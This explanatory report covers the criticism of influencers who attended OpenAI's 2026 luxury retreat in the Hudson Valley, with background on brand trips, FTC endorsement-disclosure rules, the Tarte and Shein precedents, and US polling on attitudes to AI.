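# The criticism of influencers who attended OpenAI's luxury retreat in 2026

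## What happened at the retreat and in the days after

Around the end of July 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, took a group of influencers to Wildflower Farms, a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley. Over two days the guests took classes on a new product, ChatGPT Work, met a beekeeper, painted, and ate long dinners outdoors. They posted cheerfully about the trip. Followers, strangers and other influencers then accused them of selling out to a company whose technology, in the critics' view, harms the environment and threatens people's jobs. Some guests responded publicly, and some deleted their posts. By Monday 3 August, the dispute had spread from the comment sections to the press.

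Influencers earn money from an audience on social media, mostly by promoting products. OpenAI and much of the trade prefer to call them "creators". Companies that want influencers to post about them sometimes give them travel and lodging. Marketers call this a brand trip, and guests described the retreat as OpenAI's first.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, after training on a large body of works. ChatGPT is the best-known example. The software is trained and run in data centres, buildings full of computers that use electricity and often water for cooling, and much of the anger at the guests was about these buildings. The product on show at the retreat was ChatGPT Work, which Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI faces backlash after hosting influencers at luxury ‘Summer Club’ retreat*, described as a newly launched tool that helps people draft documents,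 presentations and other material for their jobs.

### The place, the programme and the guests

Wildflower Farms covers 140 acres, and a weekend room there usually costs more than $2,000 a night, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report. The guests stayed in private cabins. In the evening they sat under trees and bistro lights at a long wooden table that seated about 30 people. They had wine and food from local farms, and the OpenAI logo glowed at the far end of the table.

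The working part of the programme consisted of classes on OpenAI's tools, including ChatGPT Work. *Блогерів, що взяли участь в PR заході OpenAI, розкритикували їхні підписники* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of TechCrunch's story, reports that one guest posted about building a website with ChatGPT and another photographed a brochure for a painting workshop. The beekeeping session counted as a wellness activity. Guests went home with OpenAI-branded canvas bags and jars of honey. The press accounts don't make clear how the hours were divided between classes and leisure, which matters because OpenAI later defended the event as mainly educational.

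The event's name is uncertain. Quartz reported that the company called it "Summer Club", and Sunil used the same name. The Next Web's *OpenAI flew influencers to a nature resort to fix its image* and several other reports give the branding as "Summer Camp". Guests wrote "summer camp" in lower case in their own captions, so "Summer Club" was most likely the official title and "summer camp" a common joke about it.

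SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* gives the fullest description of who came. OpenAI seems to have invited mainly people who already liked using AI, along with people who give career advice. SAN mentioned business, interview skills and cyberdecks (home-built portable computers) among their subjects, and gave follower counts for five guests. None of the five had as many as 250,000 followers on either TikTok or Instagram. Two of them post about AI and one is a career educator. Another, Megan Lieu, is a former data scientist who posts about technology and had 227,000 followers on Instagram and 11,000 on TikTok. Grace McCarrick, who advises people on human resources and soft skills at work, had 146,000 on TikTok and 93,100 on Instagram. People followed accounts like these for career guidance, and a fair number of those followers had strong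 views on AI.

### The first posts and the weekend's reaction

The exact dates of the retreat are unclear. Quartz reported that it took place "over the weekend", which would mean 1 and 2 August. But one guest had posted pictures from the trip on X by Friday 31 July, and McCarrick wrote the following Monday that she had gone "last week". A stay that began on the Thursday or Friday would roughly fit all three.

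Guests' posts about the retreat were positive. Lieu filmed herself checking into her cabin for "a two-day brand trip with none other than OpenAI" and advised influencers who wanted similar trips to start posting on LinkedIn, where she said it was still "early days". McCarrick's recap focused on how thoughtful she found everything, including the people, the activities and the seating plan. Another guest captioned photographs on Instagram with a line about letting an AI assistant do the work to enjoy "more of all this goodness". *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026) quoted the caption as an example of praise for the trip.

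Underneath, the mood was different. The top comment on Lieu's video read "I sold my soul for a 2 night stay cabin, guys". Another commenter remarked, with heavy irony, on how popular data centres were just then, and Lieu replied that people who hated data centres should stay off TikTok too. Someone asked a different guest whether she would film a "get ready with me" video, a popular format in which influencers dress and do their make-up on camera, before a tour of a data centre. Under McCarrick's video people complained that the trip glamorised AI, and they noticed that she had left a tap running. (She was filling a bath, as The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* explained.)

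The guest whose pictures had appeared on X that Friday got replies about "openly destroying the environment". Other X users joked that OpenAI was "sending them to nature before they turn it into a data center", or imagined a camp where the friendship bracelets were API keys, the codes that let one program use another company's service. A Reddit user said the word "dystopian" was, for once, appropriate. People on several platforms accused OpenAI of greenwashing, or making itself look better for the environment than it is.

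One guest who covers AI tools, however, had mostly positive comments when SAN looked on Monday afternoon, although one commenter accused that guest of deleting critical ones. SAN reported the accusation without confirming it. A comment section shows only what its owner has left up, and reporters tend to quote the most striking comments.

Over the same weekend the dispute spread from the comments to videos by people who had not been at the resort. On Sunday 2 August Meredith Lynch, who makes videos about politics and pop culture, published one in which she called the guests' participation "deeply disgusting and embarrassing", according to Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash*. She followed it with others about the communities that live beside data centres. Charlee Remitz said in a reaction video that taking perks from an AI company was unethical,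 and that she had spent June working unpaid to get data centres restricted. Lynch and Remitz are influencers themselves, so the dispute was partly among influencers, over which clients it is decent to accept. The journalist Taylor Lorenz described the guests on X as the target of an online cancellation.

### Replies, deletions and the press

On the morning of Monday 3 August, McCarrick answered her critics on LinkedIn. She wrote that she "didn't for one second consider it could be controversial" and "genuinely had no idea that people were this anti-AI". She had expected her audience to enjoy behind-the-scenes tips and a look at the people who shape the technology. She also wrote of an "AI psychosis" online, apparently meaning her critics' anger. SAN pointed out that the phrase more often refers to people who develop psychotic symptoms, or whose symptoms worsen, after long conversations with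 chatbots. McCarrick said that she would leave her posts up and keep publishing what she had learned.

Other guests appear to have deleted posts about the trip. SAN found that the pictures posted on X on Friday were still up on Monday morning but gone by the afternoon. After TechCrunch asked an influencer about the trip, she apparently took down her video about it but kept others that did not mention OpenAI. The Next Web described a guest, possibly the same person, who first relabelled the trip as time with "a tech company" and then deleted the OpenAI video. Maclang wrote in *OpenAI's Influencer Retreat Flop Is a Warning for AI Brands*, an article on a marketing trade site, that a few guests deleted posts or switched off comments. At least two posts seem to have been removed, but there is no reliable total.

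TechCrunch published its report that same Monday. Business Insider's was out by that evening in New York, when 凤凰网 relayed it (7:27 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing). Much of the later coverage drew on these two reports, so articles that repeat the same details, such as the beekeeper, should not be counted as independent accounts. SAN's reporter, however, had read the comment sections and watched posts go up and come down.

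- On 4 August Quartz, Sunil and The Next Web brought the story to a wider readership. Quartz noted that commenters had raised two of OpenAI's deals, a $500 billion data centre in Ohio that the company was preparing to finalise and a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. It also repeated what one commenter had told TechCrunch: "It's not a great time to brag about your $5,000-a-night suite."

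- On 5 August IBTimes UK's *Influencers Criticised for Attending OpenAI Luxury Retreat Amid AI Job Threat Concerns* (2026) made creative work the centre of the dispute. The comments that other outlets quoted word for word are nearly all about data centres, luxury or selling out, so this was partly the outlet's own emphasis. But The Verge, as The Week later cited it, also counted possible job losses among the commenters' complaints.

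- At about the same time Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, printed replies from two guests. McCarrick had told a commenter, "My morals are not compromised", adding that she wanted to be in the room with the people behind such a large change. Lieu wrote that she was "baffled" by the comments and was "moving in the direction of change, not against it".

- On 6 August Sataua's article in Fortune turned to OpenAI's judgement. Andrew Yeung, a commentator on the influencer business, called the retreat a "comms disaster" and thought the money would have been better spent on an event that taught the wider public about AI.

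- On 10 August The Week gathered the coverage into a round-up. It included a remark that Lynch had made to the magazine Inc., that the retreat felt like a "propaganda trip".

By 13 August, Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026), an article for people who work in corporate communications, was using the episode as an example in its own argument. Its one sentence on the subject said that the "Summer Club" had backfired and that the participants had faced criticism over AI's environmental impact, job displacement and corporate power. It mentioned the luxury only in an adjective and left out the accusation that the participants had sold out. Anyone who first came across the story at that point would have taken it for a dispute about AI policy, but many of the original commenters had been making fun of particular people in a nice cabin.

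### OpenAI's statement and what the company did not disclose

OpenAI responded through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who described the retreat to TechCrunch as education-led. He said it was meant to give guests hands-on experience with the company's tools, including the new ChatGPT Work, so that they could demonstrate them to their audiences. The retreat was part of a broader marketing effort to help people understand practical uses of ChatGPT.

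Pusateri said that creators "are an important part of our community" and are how people now get information and learn about OpenAI's products. He said the company welcomed "healthy debate as AI becomes more prevalent", valued creators who came to its events and asked "tough questions", and would continue to value them "just as we do traditional media and other marketing partners".

SAN received much the same statement, and USA TODAY and Fast Company did too, judging by Marketing-Interactive and The Week. It was therefore a prepared text, and it doesn't mention data centres, jobs or the choice of a luxury resort. Sataua reported that the company also said working with creators in this way is standard practice across the technology industry.

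The word "education" is partly fair, since there were classes and at least one guest built a website. But the guests were learning the product in order to show it to others, which was also marketing, and Pusateri grouped them with "other marketing partners". Maclang, drawing on TechCrunch and NBC News, described their posts as mostly cabins, excursions and meals, with only scattered material about the product. McCarrick did promise to post "cool use cases" afterwards, so it may be a little unfair to judge the teaching by the weekend's posts alone.

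OpenAI would not tell SAN how many influencers it had invited to the retreat or how many had declined. Business Insider asked whether the guests were paid, whether OpenAI covered their travel or lodging, and whether they had to post about the event. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI did not answer, and neither did several influencers whom Business Insider contacted.

The table for about 30 gives a rough idea of the size of the party, though some of the people at it may have worked for OpenAI. One guest wrote that ChatGPT "flew me out", which suggests that the company bought at least that person's ticket. McCarrick said that more men than women had attended and that the women were getting most of the abuse, while Maclang wrote that most of the guests were women. Without a guest list, it is unclear who is right.

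The most important detail not publicly known is whether any guest received a fee on top of the free stay, which was itself worth a good deal. People on every side guessed. Lynch spoke of guests "cashing their Sam Altman checks", a reference to OpenAI's chief executive. SAN, in a note on why the story mattered, called the retreat a "paid brand trip", although OpenAI had not confirmed paying a fee. Muse by Clios' *OpenAI Sent Creators to a Lux Outdoor Retreat*, an opinion piece in the advertising trade press, marvelled that the guests had agreed to go "seemingly unpaid".

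## The brand trip as a form of advertising

The retreat was advertising whether or not OpenAI paid anyone a fee. A company chooses the guests on a brand trip for their audiences, expecting or hoping they will post, and the trip provides most of what they film. In June 2023, Time described the usual arrangement as free flights, rooms and products in exchange for posts. In January 2023, however, the make-up company Tarte took 50 influencers to the United Arab Emirates and, according to its chief executive, neither paid them nor required them to post.

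### What each side gets

Guests get a holiday and some status. The Verge's *How an OpenAI influencer trip backfired* called an invitation a mark of legitimacy that can leave uninvited influencers resentful. Guests can also mention the invitation to future sponsors, which probably matters more to people with mid-sized followings, like OpenAI's guests, than to stars.

A company that hosts a brand trip gets favorable posts from people their followers already trust, often for less than it would pay for advertisements. Alix Earle, one of Tarte's guests, had more than 4 million followers and, by one estimate, charged $40,000 to $70,000 for a sponsored post. Time counted 15 posts from her trip, which at those rates would have cost Tarte between $600,000 and $1.05 million. The posts were worth somewhat less than that to Tarte, because a company that pays for a post can insist on its own product,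 and Tarte's guests also used other brands' make-up in their videos.

Without a contract, a guest is free to criticise the host or to post nothing, but one reason to be nice is the hope of another invitation. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against deceptive advertising, warn that reviewers who receive free samples may expect them to stop after a negative review, whatever the company has promised. One invitation sometimes leads to another. Kenya Freeman, a fashion designer, had worked with the clothing company Shein for two years when it invited her on a 2023 trip to China, after she had gone to one of its events.

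Enjoyment has a similar effect. Someone who has just enjoyed a two-day trip will usually write a friendly post about it, and some of that friendliness carries over to the company that hosted it. None of this requires a guest to lie. Since OpenAI seems to have invited mostly people who already liked AI, much of the praise might have come without the trip.

Influencers who accept brand trips risk their reputations. Catalina Goanta, an expert on influencer marketing at Utrecht University, told Time that the Shein trip would hurt the influencers more than the company. From Day One's *For influencers a free brand trip can come with a price* cited OpenAI's retreat as a newer example and reported that the posts still online were full of critical comments.

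### Paid posts, gifts, courses and press trips

For a paid post, the company pays the influencer an agreed fee for the message and often approves the text before it appears. An influencer who receives a gifted product has more freedom. In one of the FTC's examples, a toolmaker sends a woodworking influencer an expensive lathe in the hope of a mention. A brand trip is much like this gift, except that the woodworker can judge the lathe by using it. A guest learns nothing about ChatGPT Work from two nights in a cabin, though the stay may well influence what they say about it.

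OpenAI gave the places in its classes to people with audiences. Usually, the learner or an employer pays for a training course, and the organiser has no interest in how many followers the learner has.

The closest relative is the press trip, on which a company pays for journalists to attend a launch or see a factory. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, leaned on this likeness when he compared creators with "traditional media". Newsrooms differ in what they accept. Some refuse free travel from the companies they cover, and others take it and tell readers who paid. Either way, a staff reporter has a salary from someone other than the host, and an editor who stayed at home decides what to print. (Freelance travel writers often have neither protection, and their position is closer to an influencer's.)

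FTC staff say that influencers face no higher standard than reviewers in traditional media, because the test in both cases is whether the audience understands the reviewer's relationship to the company. Readers of a newspaper's film critic probably know that the critic works for the paper and did not buy the ticket, but people who see a TikTok video may not know that a company gave the speaker anything.

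OpenAI's comparison is fair in that the same law covers both groups, but it fails on the question of who employs them. Pusateri counted both groups as marketing partners, and a newspaper that described itself that way would have to explain this to its readers.

### What a guest has to disclose

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (eCFR, 2023), last revised in July 2023, define an endorsement as any promotional message that consumers are likely to take for the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A tag or a silent demonstration can qualify. The "product" can be a service, a company or a whole industry, so praise for OpenAI as a host could count as an endorsement, as could praise for ChatGPT Work.

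An endorser has to disclose any material connection, meaning a tie to the company that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. This applies even if only a significant minority of the audience is unaware of the tie. Besides money, a material connection can be early access to a product or the possibility of later payment. Free goods also count, even if they are unrelated to the endorsed product and the company never asked for a post.

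In an FTC staff example that closely resembles the retreat, a company flies a blogger to a product launch and puts them up in a hotel for a couple of nights, with no other payment. The staff advise the blogger to disclose the travel and the hotel.

The disclosure must also be hard to miss and easy to understand. On social media it should be unavoidable, so putting it on the profile page, in the comments or behind a "more" link is not enough. If the praise is in a video, the disclosure should be in the video too, and it should be both spoken and shown if the praise is. FTC staff think a TikTok video's text description is very unlikely to be enough on its own, and they advise against relying only on a platform's built-in label. Because people see posts one at a time, each promotional post from a trip needs its own disclosure.

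In a brochure for influencers, FTC staff recommend plain terms such as "ad" and "sponsored" and warn against "collab" and "spon". Elsewhere they reject "#hosted" and "#comped" as unclear. Guests need not state what a trip was worth. But mentioning only one benefit implies there were no others, so "OpenAI paid for my trip" would mislead if the guest had also received a fee. Because OpenAI has said nothing about fees, outsiders cannot easily judge even a well-worded post.

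The three captions below are illustrative, and two are modelled on what guests reportedly wrote or said. A verdict on a real post would depend on the whole post, including any on-screen label.

- "Two-day brand trip with OpenAI." This is close to how Megan Lieu introduced her video, and it is probably adequate. It names the company, and most people who follow influencers know that the brand pays for a brand trip. FTC staff accept a sentence such as "XYZ brand flew me to Hawaii for their launch event", if the brand gave nothing else. The weak point is that "brand trip" is trade jargon. If a significant minority of viewers did not realise that the trip was free, the caption would fall short, and "OpenAI paid for my trip" would be safer.

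- "Thank you @openai for two magical days." This fails. FTC staff point out that a person may thank a company simply for making a good product, and that a tag is an endorsement, with no information about who paid. "Thanks to OpenAI for the free trip" would do. The real caption that Sataua quoted began "got to go to summer camp with @openai @chatgpt", and those words alone have much the same weakness. A reader might guess that the trip was a treat but would have to guess.

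- "Two days in the woods with a tech company." This is roughly how one guest relabelled the trip, according to The Next Web. If the pictures show ChatGPT or an OpenAI bag, the caption fails, because it conceals the giver. FTC staff reject "I received free tickets" for that reason. If nothing in the post identifies OpenAI, however, there may be no endorsement to disclose. In the FTC's example of a golfer who posts a paid video, the post counts as an endorsement only if viewers can readily identify the brand of ball. So the vaguest of the three captions could be lawful in some posts, though followers who later learned the company's name might feel more deceived by it than by the other two.

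The FTC's guides explain how the agency interprets the statute that bans deceptive advertising, but they do not have the force of law themselves. Whether a post violated the statute would depend on the facts of that post. FTC staff say they usually pursue advertisers and their ad agencies, although an individual who ignores warnings can also face action. An advertiser should tell its guests to disclose the connection, check their posts and act when a disclosure is missing. If the disclosures at Wildflower Farms were poor, OpenAI would bear much of the responsibility.

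### What the retreat may have cost

Maclang reported that cabins at the resort cost roughly $2,250 to $5,400 a night. The commentator Andrew Yeung estimated that the event cost $10,000 per person. The table shows totals based on these figures. Some rows use a count of 30 people, which is probably too high because it treats everyone at the long dinner table as a guest with a separate cabin.

| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
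|---|---|---|
| One cabin, one night | $2,250 to $5,400 | Reported room rates |
| One cabin, two nights | $4,500 to $10,800 | Calculated from the room rates |
| Whole retreat, per guest | $10,000 | Yeung's estimate |
| Cabins for 30, two nights | $135,000 to $324,000 | Calculated, assuming 30 guests |
| Whole retreat for 30 | $300,000 | Calculated from Yeung's estimate, assuming 30 guests |

None of these figures is OpenAI's actual bill. Yeung's is plausible. It would leave $5,500 per guest for travel, food, classes and the beekeeper if everyone stayed in the cheapest cabins, though the most expensive lodging alone would exceed it. The "$5,000-a-night suite" mentioned by a commenter in Quartz (2026) is near the top of the price range, and most guests may have had something cheaper.

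OpenAI may also have paid much less than the room rates. After the Tarte trip, a TikTok user who said she used to organise such trips explained that hotels and excursion companies had mostly given her their services free in exchange for exposure. Such a discount would lower OpenAI's costs but not the value of the stay to the guest, which is what an audience needs to know. Even $300,000 would be a tiny sum for a company negotiating a $500 billion data centre deal, and the people who complained about the expense were mostly reacting to how it looked.

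### Tarte's trip to Dubai

In January 2023 Tarte invited 50 influencers from eight countries, each with a companion, to the launch of a makeup foundation. Several of the influencers had audiences in the millions. The company billed the destination as Dubai, but the guests stayed at the Ritz-Carlton in Ras Al Khaimah, in private villas stocked with beauty products, clothes and other gifts. The first videos showed them flying business class.

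Viewers began to add up the trip's cost. Jack McGuire, a blogger at the media company Barstool Sports, estimated the flights at more than $22,000 a ticket and said, according to Fox News, that the economics of the trip "do not make sense". McGuire assumed first-class seats, so his estimate may be too high if Time was right that the seats were in business class. Others called the trip tone-deaf because many people thought the United States was close to a recession, but Time reported no objections to foundation itself.

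Maureen Kelly, Tarte's founder and chief executive, replied in the trade publication Glossy. She said Tarte had long put its marketing budget into relationships with influencers, and that Sephora's Middle East business was a partner in the trip. She added that the guests were putting their lives on hold for a 14-hour flight, so the company wanted to make it pleasant. She would not give the total cost and did not respond to the charge of tone-deafness.

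The criticism seems to have done Tarte little immediate harm. Videos under one of its hashtags had drawn more than 140 million views when Time wrote about the trip, and Time concluded that the company and its guests had got the attention they wanted. Some of those views may have come from videos of Tarte's earlier trips to Hawaii and Bora Bora, and the count doesn't measure sales.

### Shein's factory tour

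In June 2023, Shein, which sells very cheap clothes, took a small group of influencers to see its operations in Guangzhou. It had faced years of allegations about how its suppliers made the clothes. Wired had cited an audit by Shein itself that found "zero tolerance violations", which could include forced or underage labour, at 12 per cent of suppliers. A documentary on Britain's Channel 4 had shown employees working up to 18 hours a day with one day off a month. Shein had either denied such allegations or promised to correct the problems. It was also reportedly planning to sell shares in the United States, and two dozen members of Congress wanted regulators to block the sale until the company could show that it did not use forced labour.

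The guests praised Shein in their videos. Destene Sudduth said she had expected to see people "slaving away" and had found workers who were "chill" and "not even sweating". Dani Carbonari, who had more than 297,000 followers on TikTok, described herself as an "investigative journalist" on the trip. Critics accused the guests of repeating the company's publicity, and Goanta thought the journalist remark was Carbonari's worst mistake, because the posts sounded like those of a company spokesperson. Her case is a reason to be cautious about grouping influencers with reporters, since she had toured a site that Shein chose and, by her own account, had signed a deal with the company.

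Shein answered that it was committed to transparency and that the trip was a way of listening to feedback. Carbonari rejected the word "sellout" and accused some critics of racism and xenophobia, then deleted those replies and the original video. Freeman told Time she had gone to see for herself whether the allegations were true. She said she took the human rights concerns seriously but found them hard to absorb from people who were also telling her to jump off a bridge.

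One of the guests on Shein's factory tour later ended her relationship with the company, as SAN noted when it compared the tour with OpenAI's retreat. The tour's effect on Shein is harder to determine. *Influencers are getting blasted for a factory tour* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that influencers who made videos of their Shein purchases said the videos were already losing viewers before the tour, so the tour can't have started that decline. It was unclear what had happened to Shein's sales.

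### Luxury or the sponsor

Critics of Tarte's launch objected to its luxury and would have had no complaint about a modest one. Shein's trip to Guangzhou drew criticism because of its sponsor, so spending less on it would not have satisfied critics. Critics of the influencers who attended OpenAI's retreat objected to both the luxury and the sponsor.

The complaint about luxury has little to do with AI. Axios linked the retreat to a wider weariness with influencers, citing a viral "no influencers" sign on Nantucket. It added that the gap between rich and poor had left audiences irritated by flashy brand trips. One sign is thin evidence of a trend, but Time had described a similar resentment in 2023, when critics felt that influencers earned too much for too little work. Time also suggested that TikTok had shown brand trips to many people who had never watched the YouTube stars who routinely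 took them.

Tarte is a beauty brand, and it met plenty of resistance, so Maclang's explanation of what went wrong at Wildflower Farms is a little too simple. Maclang argued that OpenAI had borrowed a format from beauty and fashion brands, whose audiences put up little resistance. Beauty brands do mostly avoid the second complaint.

Most of the comments that reporters quoted in August 2026 were about the sponsor, OpenAI. The remarks about data centres would have applied just as well if the company had taught the same classes in an ordinary conference room. If Tarte had hosted a retreat at Wildflower Farms instead, some viewers would have complained about the price, but jokes about turning the woods into a data centre would have made no sense. The full set of comments may have contained a larger share of general irritation with influencers, because comments that mention AI make a better story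 about OpenAI.

The top comment under Lieu's video, about selling a soul for two nights in a cabin, is funny because two nights is so little to get in return. The criticism is about the guest's independence, and it would apply almost as well to a stay at a grander resort. From Day One found that critics also kept asking how a company whose technology harms the environment could choose a place so immersed in nature, a question they could also have asked about a cheap campsite.

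Yeung's alternative, an event to teach the wider public about AI, would have avoided both the luxury and the resentment among people who weren't invited. It would also have given critics fewer pictures to share, though people who object to OpenAI itself would probably still have objected.

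## Why AI companies court influencers

OpenAI could have wanted three things from the retreat: to teach people to use ChatGPT Work, to win customers for it, and to improve the public's view of AI. News reports tended to treat these as one goal. They overlap, since someone who learns to use a tool may later pay for it and come to like the company, but success would mean something different for each. Teaching works if viewers can do something they couldn't do before, and a sales campaign works if they sign up, whatever they think of OpenAI. A campaign to improve AI's reputation could succeed even with people who never open ChatGPT.

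OpenAI publicly emphasized the retreat's teaching. The classes fit that account, though the beekeeping fits it less well. The guest list also supports it, because it included career advisers, whose followers expect practical tips. Megan Lieu, for example, had already shown her followers how to use ChatGPT to write LinkedIn posts that "don't sound like AI slop", according to SAN.

### Paid posts and the search for customers

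OpenAI had been paying influencers for months before the retreat. *Find influencers who have collaborated with OpenAI* (2026), a page from Modash, which sells data on influencers, lists 24 people with at least one post sponsored by OpenAI. Two of the posts, both from 26 March 2026, promote Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software. Michelle Lawson, a computer science student, suggested using it to make something to show off one's experience. Jean Tran, who posts about science and college life, had used it to build an interactive map of signals in the brain.

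Both posts used the hashtag "#ChatGPTPartner" and mentioned $100 of free credit for students in the United States and Canada. Lawson offered a link to anyone who commented "Codex". The videos taught viewers something by demonstrating the product, but free credit and a link are ordinary ways to find customers.

Tran's video appears to have had 2.4 million views but only about 1,100 likes, roughly a quarter as many likes as she usually gets. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI paid to show it as an advertisement to people who didn't follow her. If so, the company was using her to present its advertising as well as to reach her followers.

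The total of 24 is only a rough guide. One entry is a post by the designer Ken Fulk announcing a partnership with OpenAI and a $500 million commitment by the company. He posted it on 1 April, so it may have been a joke.

OpenAI also advertised directly to consumers. In July 2026 it launched a campaign for GPT-Live, a voice feature of ChatGPT. Brandon McGraw, its interim marketing chief for consumer products and hardware, told Marketing-Interactive that the campaign should make the technology feel "approachable rather than technical". That would help sell the product and might also make people less nervous about AI.

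New users had become more valuable to OpenAI because it now sold advertising inside ChatGPT. It opened its self-service advertising system to small businesses in May, and Quartz reported that it had dropped a $50,000 minimum. By the end of August, less than 200 days after its launch, ChatGPT's advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI sold advertisements in more than 40 countries and had over a billion weekly users.

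Those figures work out at a little under $1 a year per weekly user. At that rate, a retreat costing $300,000, roughly the total Andrew Yeung's estimate implies, would have to bring in more than 300,000 extra users for a year to pay for itself through advertising. Influencers with fewer than 250,000 followers each would struggle to do that in a weekend. Subscriptions bring in far more per person, so OpenAI probably cared more about finding paying users for ChatGPT Work. No one at the company has said the retreat was meant to help its advertising business.

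### Reputation and the hiring of Charles Porch

OpenAI has said publicly that it wants people to think better of AI, though not in connection with the retreat. In April 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI and the rest of the industry "need to do a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reported the remark after two violent incidents. A man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and someone had fired 13 shots into the house of an Indiana councilman who supported a data centre. Lehane partly blamed alarming predictions about AI, which he called "not necessarily responsible".

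A company that believes it has explained itself badly has an obvious reason to turn to influencers, who explain things to strangers for a living. The Next Web went further and presented the retreat as an effort to repair OpenAI's image, which is a reasonable guess but the outlet's own interpretation.

Several reports also pointed to Charles Porch, whom OpenAI hired from Instagram in early 2026 as its first vice president of global creative partnerships. He had helped arrange the launch of a Beyoncé album on Instagram. *OpenAI hires away Instagram’s VP of global partnerships* quotes him telling Vanity Fair that he would talk to creative communities around the world to work out "how we build the best products to serve them". Particle.news' *OpenAI Taps Instagram Veteran Charles Porch to Lead Global Creative Partnerships* adds that he would start in March and planned a "listening tour" in the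 spring to hear people's hopes and fears about AI.

FutureParty's *OpenAI Hires Charles Porch To Head Creative Partnerships* described Porch's job more as winning creative people over to AI. OpenAI had angered copyright owners by training its models on their work and by the way it released Sora, its video generator, though it had also signed a billion-dollar deal with Disney to use some of Disney's characters. OpenAI may have hired Porch both to listen and to persuade, since people who feel heard are easier to win over.

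The retreat fits Porch's job only loosely. His contacts were in music, film and fashion, while the known guests mostly gave advice about careers or technology. Quartz and The Next Web mentioned his hiring in their stories about the retreat, but neither reported that he organised it.

### What Americans think of AI

Lehane was right that the industry had a problem. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March and found that 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. AI's net rating of −20 points was between those of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations (−18), and the Democratic Party (−22).

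However, voters had milder feelings about AI. Only 22% were "very negative" about it, compared with 47% for the immigration agency, and 27% were neutral, compared with 6%. This gives AI companies more neutral voters to try to persuade.

Poll results depend a good deal on the question, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from that year by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. He included only surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people answered negatively than positively.

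The table shows the NBC poll alongside polls from three of those pollsters. The Pew wording comes from Pew Research Center (2026). The Annenberg row uses an earlier round of the survey than the one Roser used, and its description of the question comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

| Pollster | What people were asked | Sample and dates in 2026 | Positive | Negative |
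|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Their feelings about AI, on a five-point scale | 1,000 registered voters, 27 February to 3 March | 26% | 46% |
| NBC News | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks or the reverse | The same voters | 34% | 57% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the United States over the next decade | 1,330 adults, February to March | 17% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more good or more harm | 1,397 adults, 19 to 23 March | 34% | 55% |
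| Pew Research Center | Whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned | 3,488 adults, 22 to 28 June | 9% | 52% |

The share of Americans who are positive about AI ranges from 9% to 34% across the polls, and much of the gap comes from the answers each poll offered. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The two questions with the most positive results made people choose between good and bad. Quoting only Pew's 9% makes Americans sound more hostile to AI than they are.

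The trend is also negative. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, and by June 2026 it was more than five to one. (The 2021 wording was slightly different, as Roser points out.)

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% to 54%). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 27% thought the pace was about right.

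The AP-NORC result is better evidence of worry than of dislike, since a person can like ChatGPT and still give that answer. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so regulation could catch up. The poll came almost two months after the retreat, so it can't show exactly what the public thought that weekend, though Pew's June survey suggests the mood was already poor.

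This is partly specific to the United States. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026).

### Using AI without liking it

Many Americans who are wary of AI also use it. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters had used a tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in the previous two or three months, while 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Those shares total 113%, so at least 13% of voters were in both groups, and the overlap is probably much larger. About a quarter of American adults used chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

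OpenAI might hope that teaching people to use ChatGPT would also make them like AI. The Annenberg survey of February and March provides some support for this, as 23% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 11% of people who didn't use it. But 34% of the heavy users expected a negative effect. People who already like AI also probably use it more, so the difference between the groups may overstate how much a few lessons would change people's views.

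Gallup found that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest rise in any age group. Familiarity with AI grew over the same period. If OpenAI wanted to reach people who were turning against its technology, TikTok and Instagram were sensible places to do it, but a cheerful video there was also likely to meet a hostile audience.

### Political persuasion

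The industry spends some of its money on changing laws. Leading the Future, which began in 2025, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement from the super PAC's network supporting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and didn't mention AI explicitly. Its closest reference was to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

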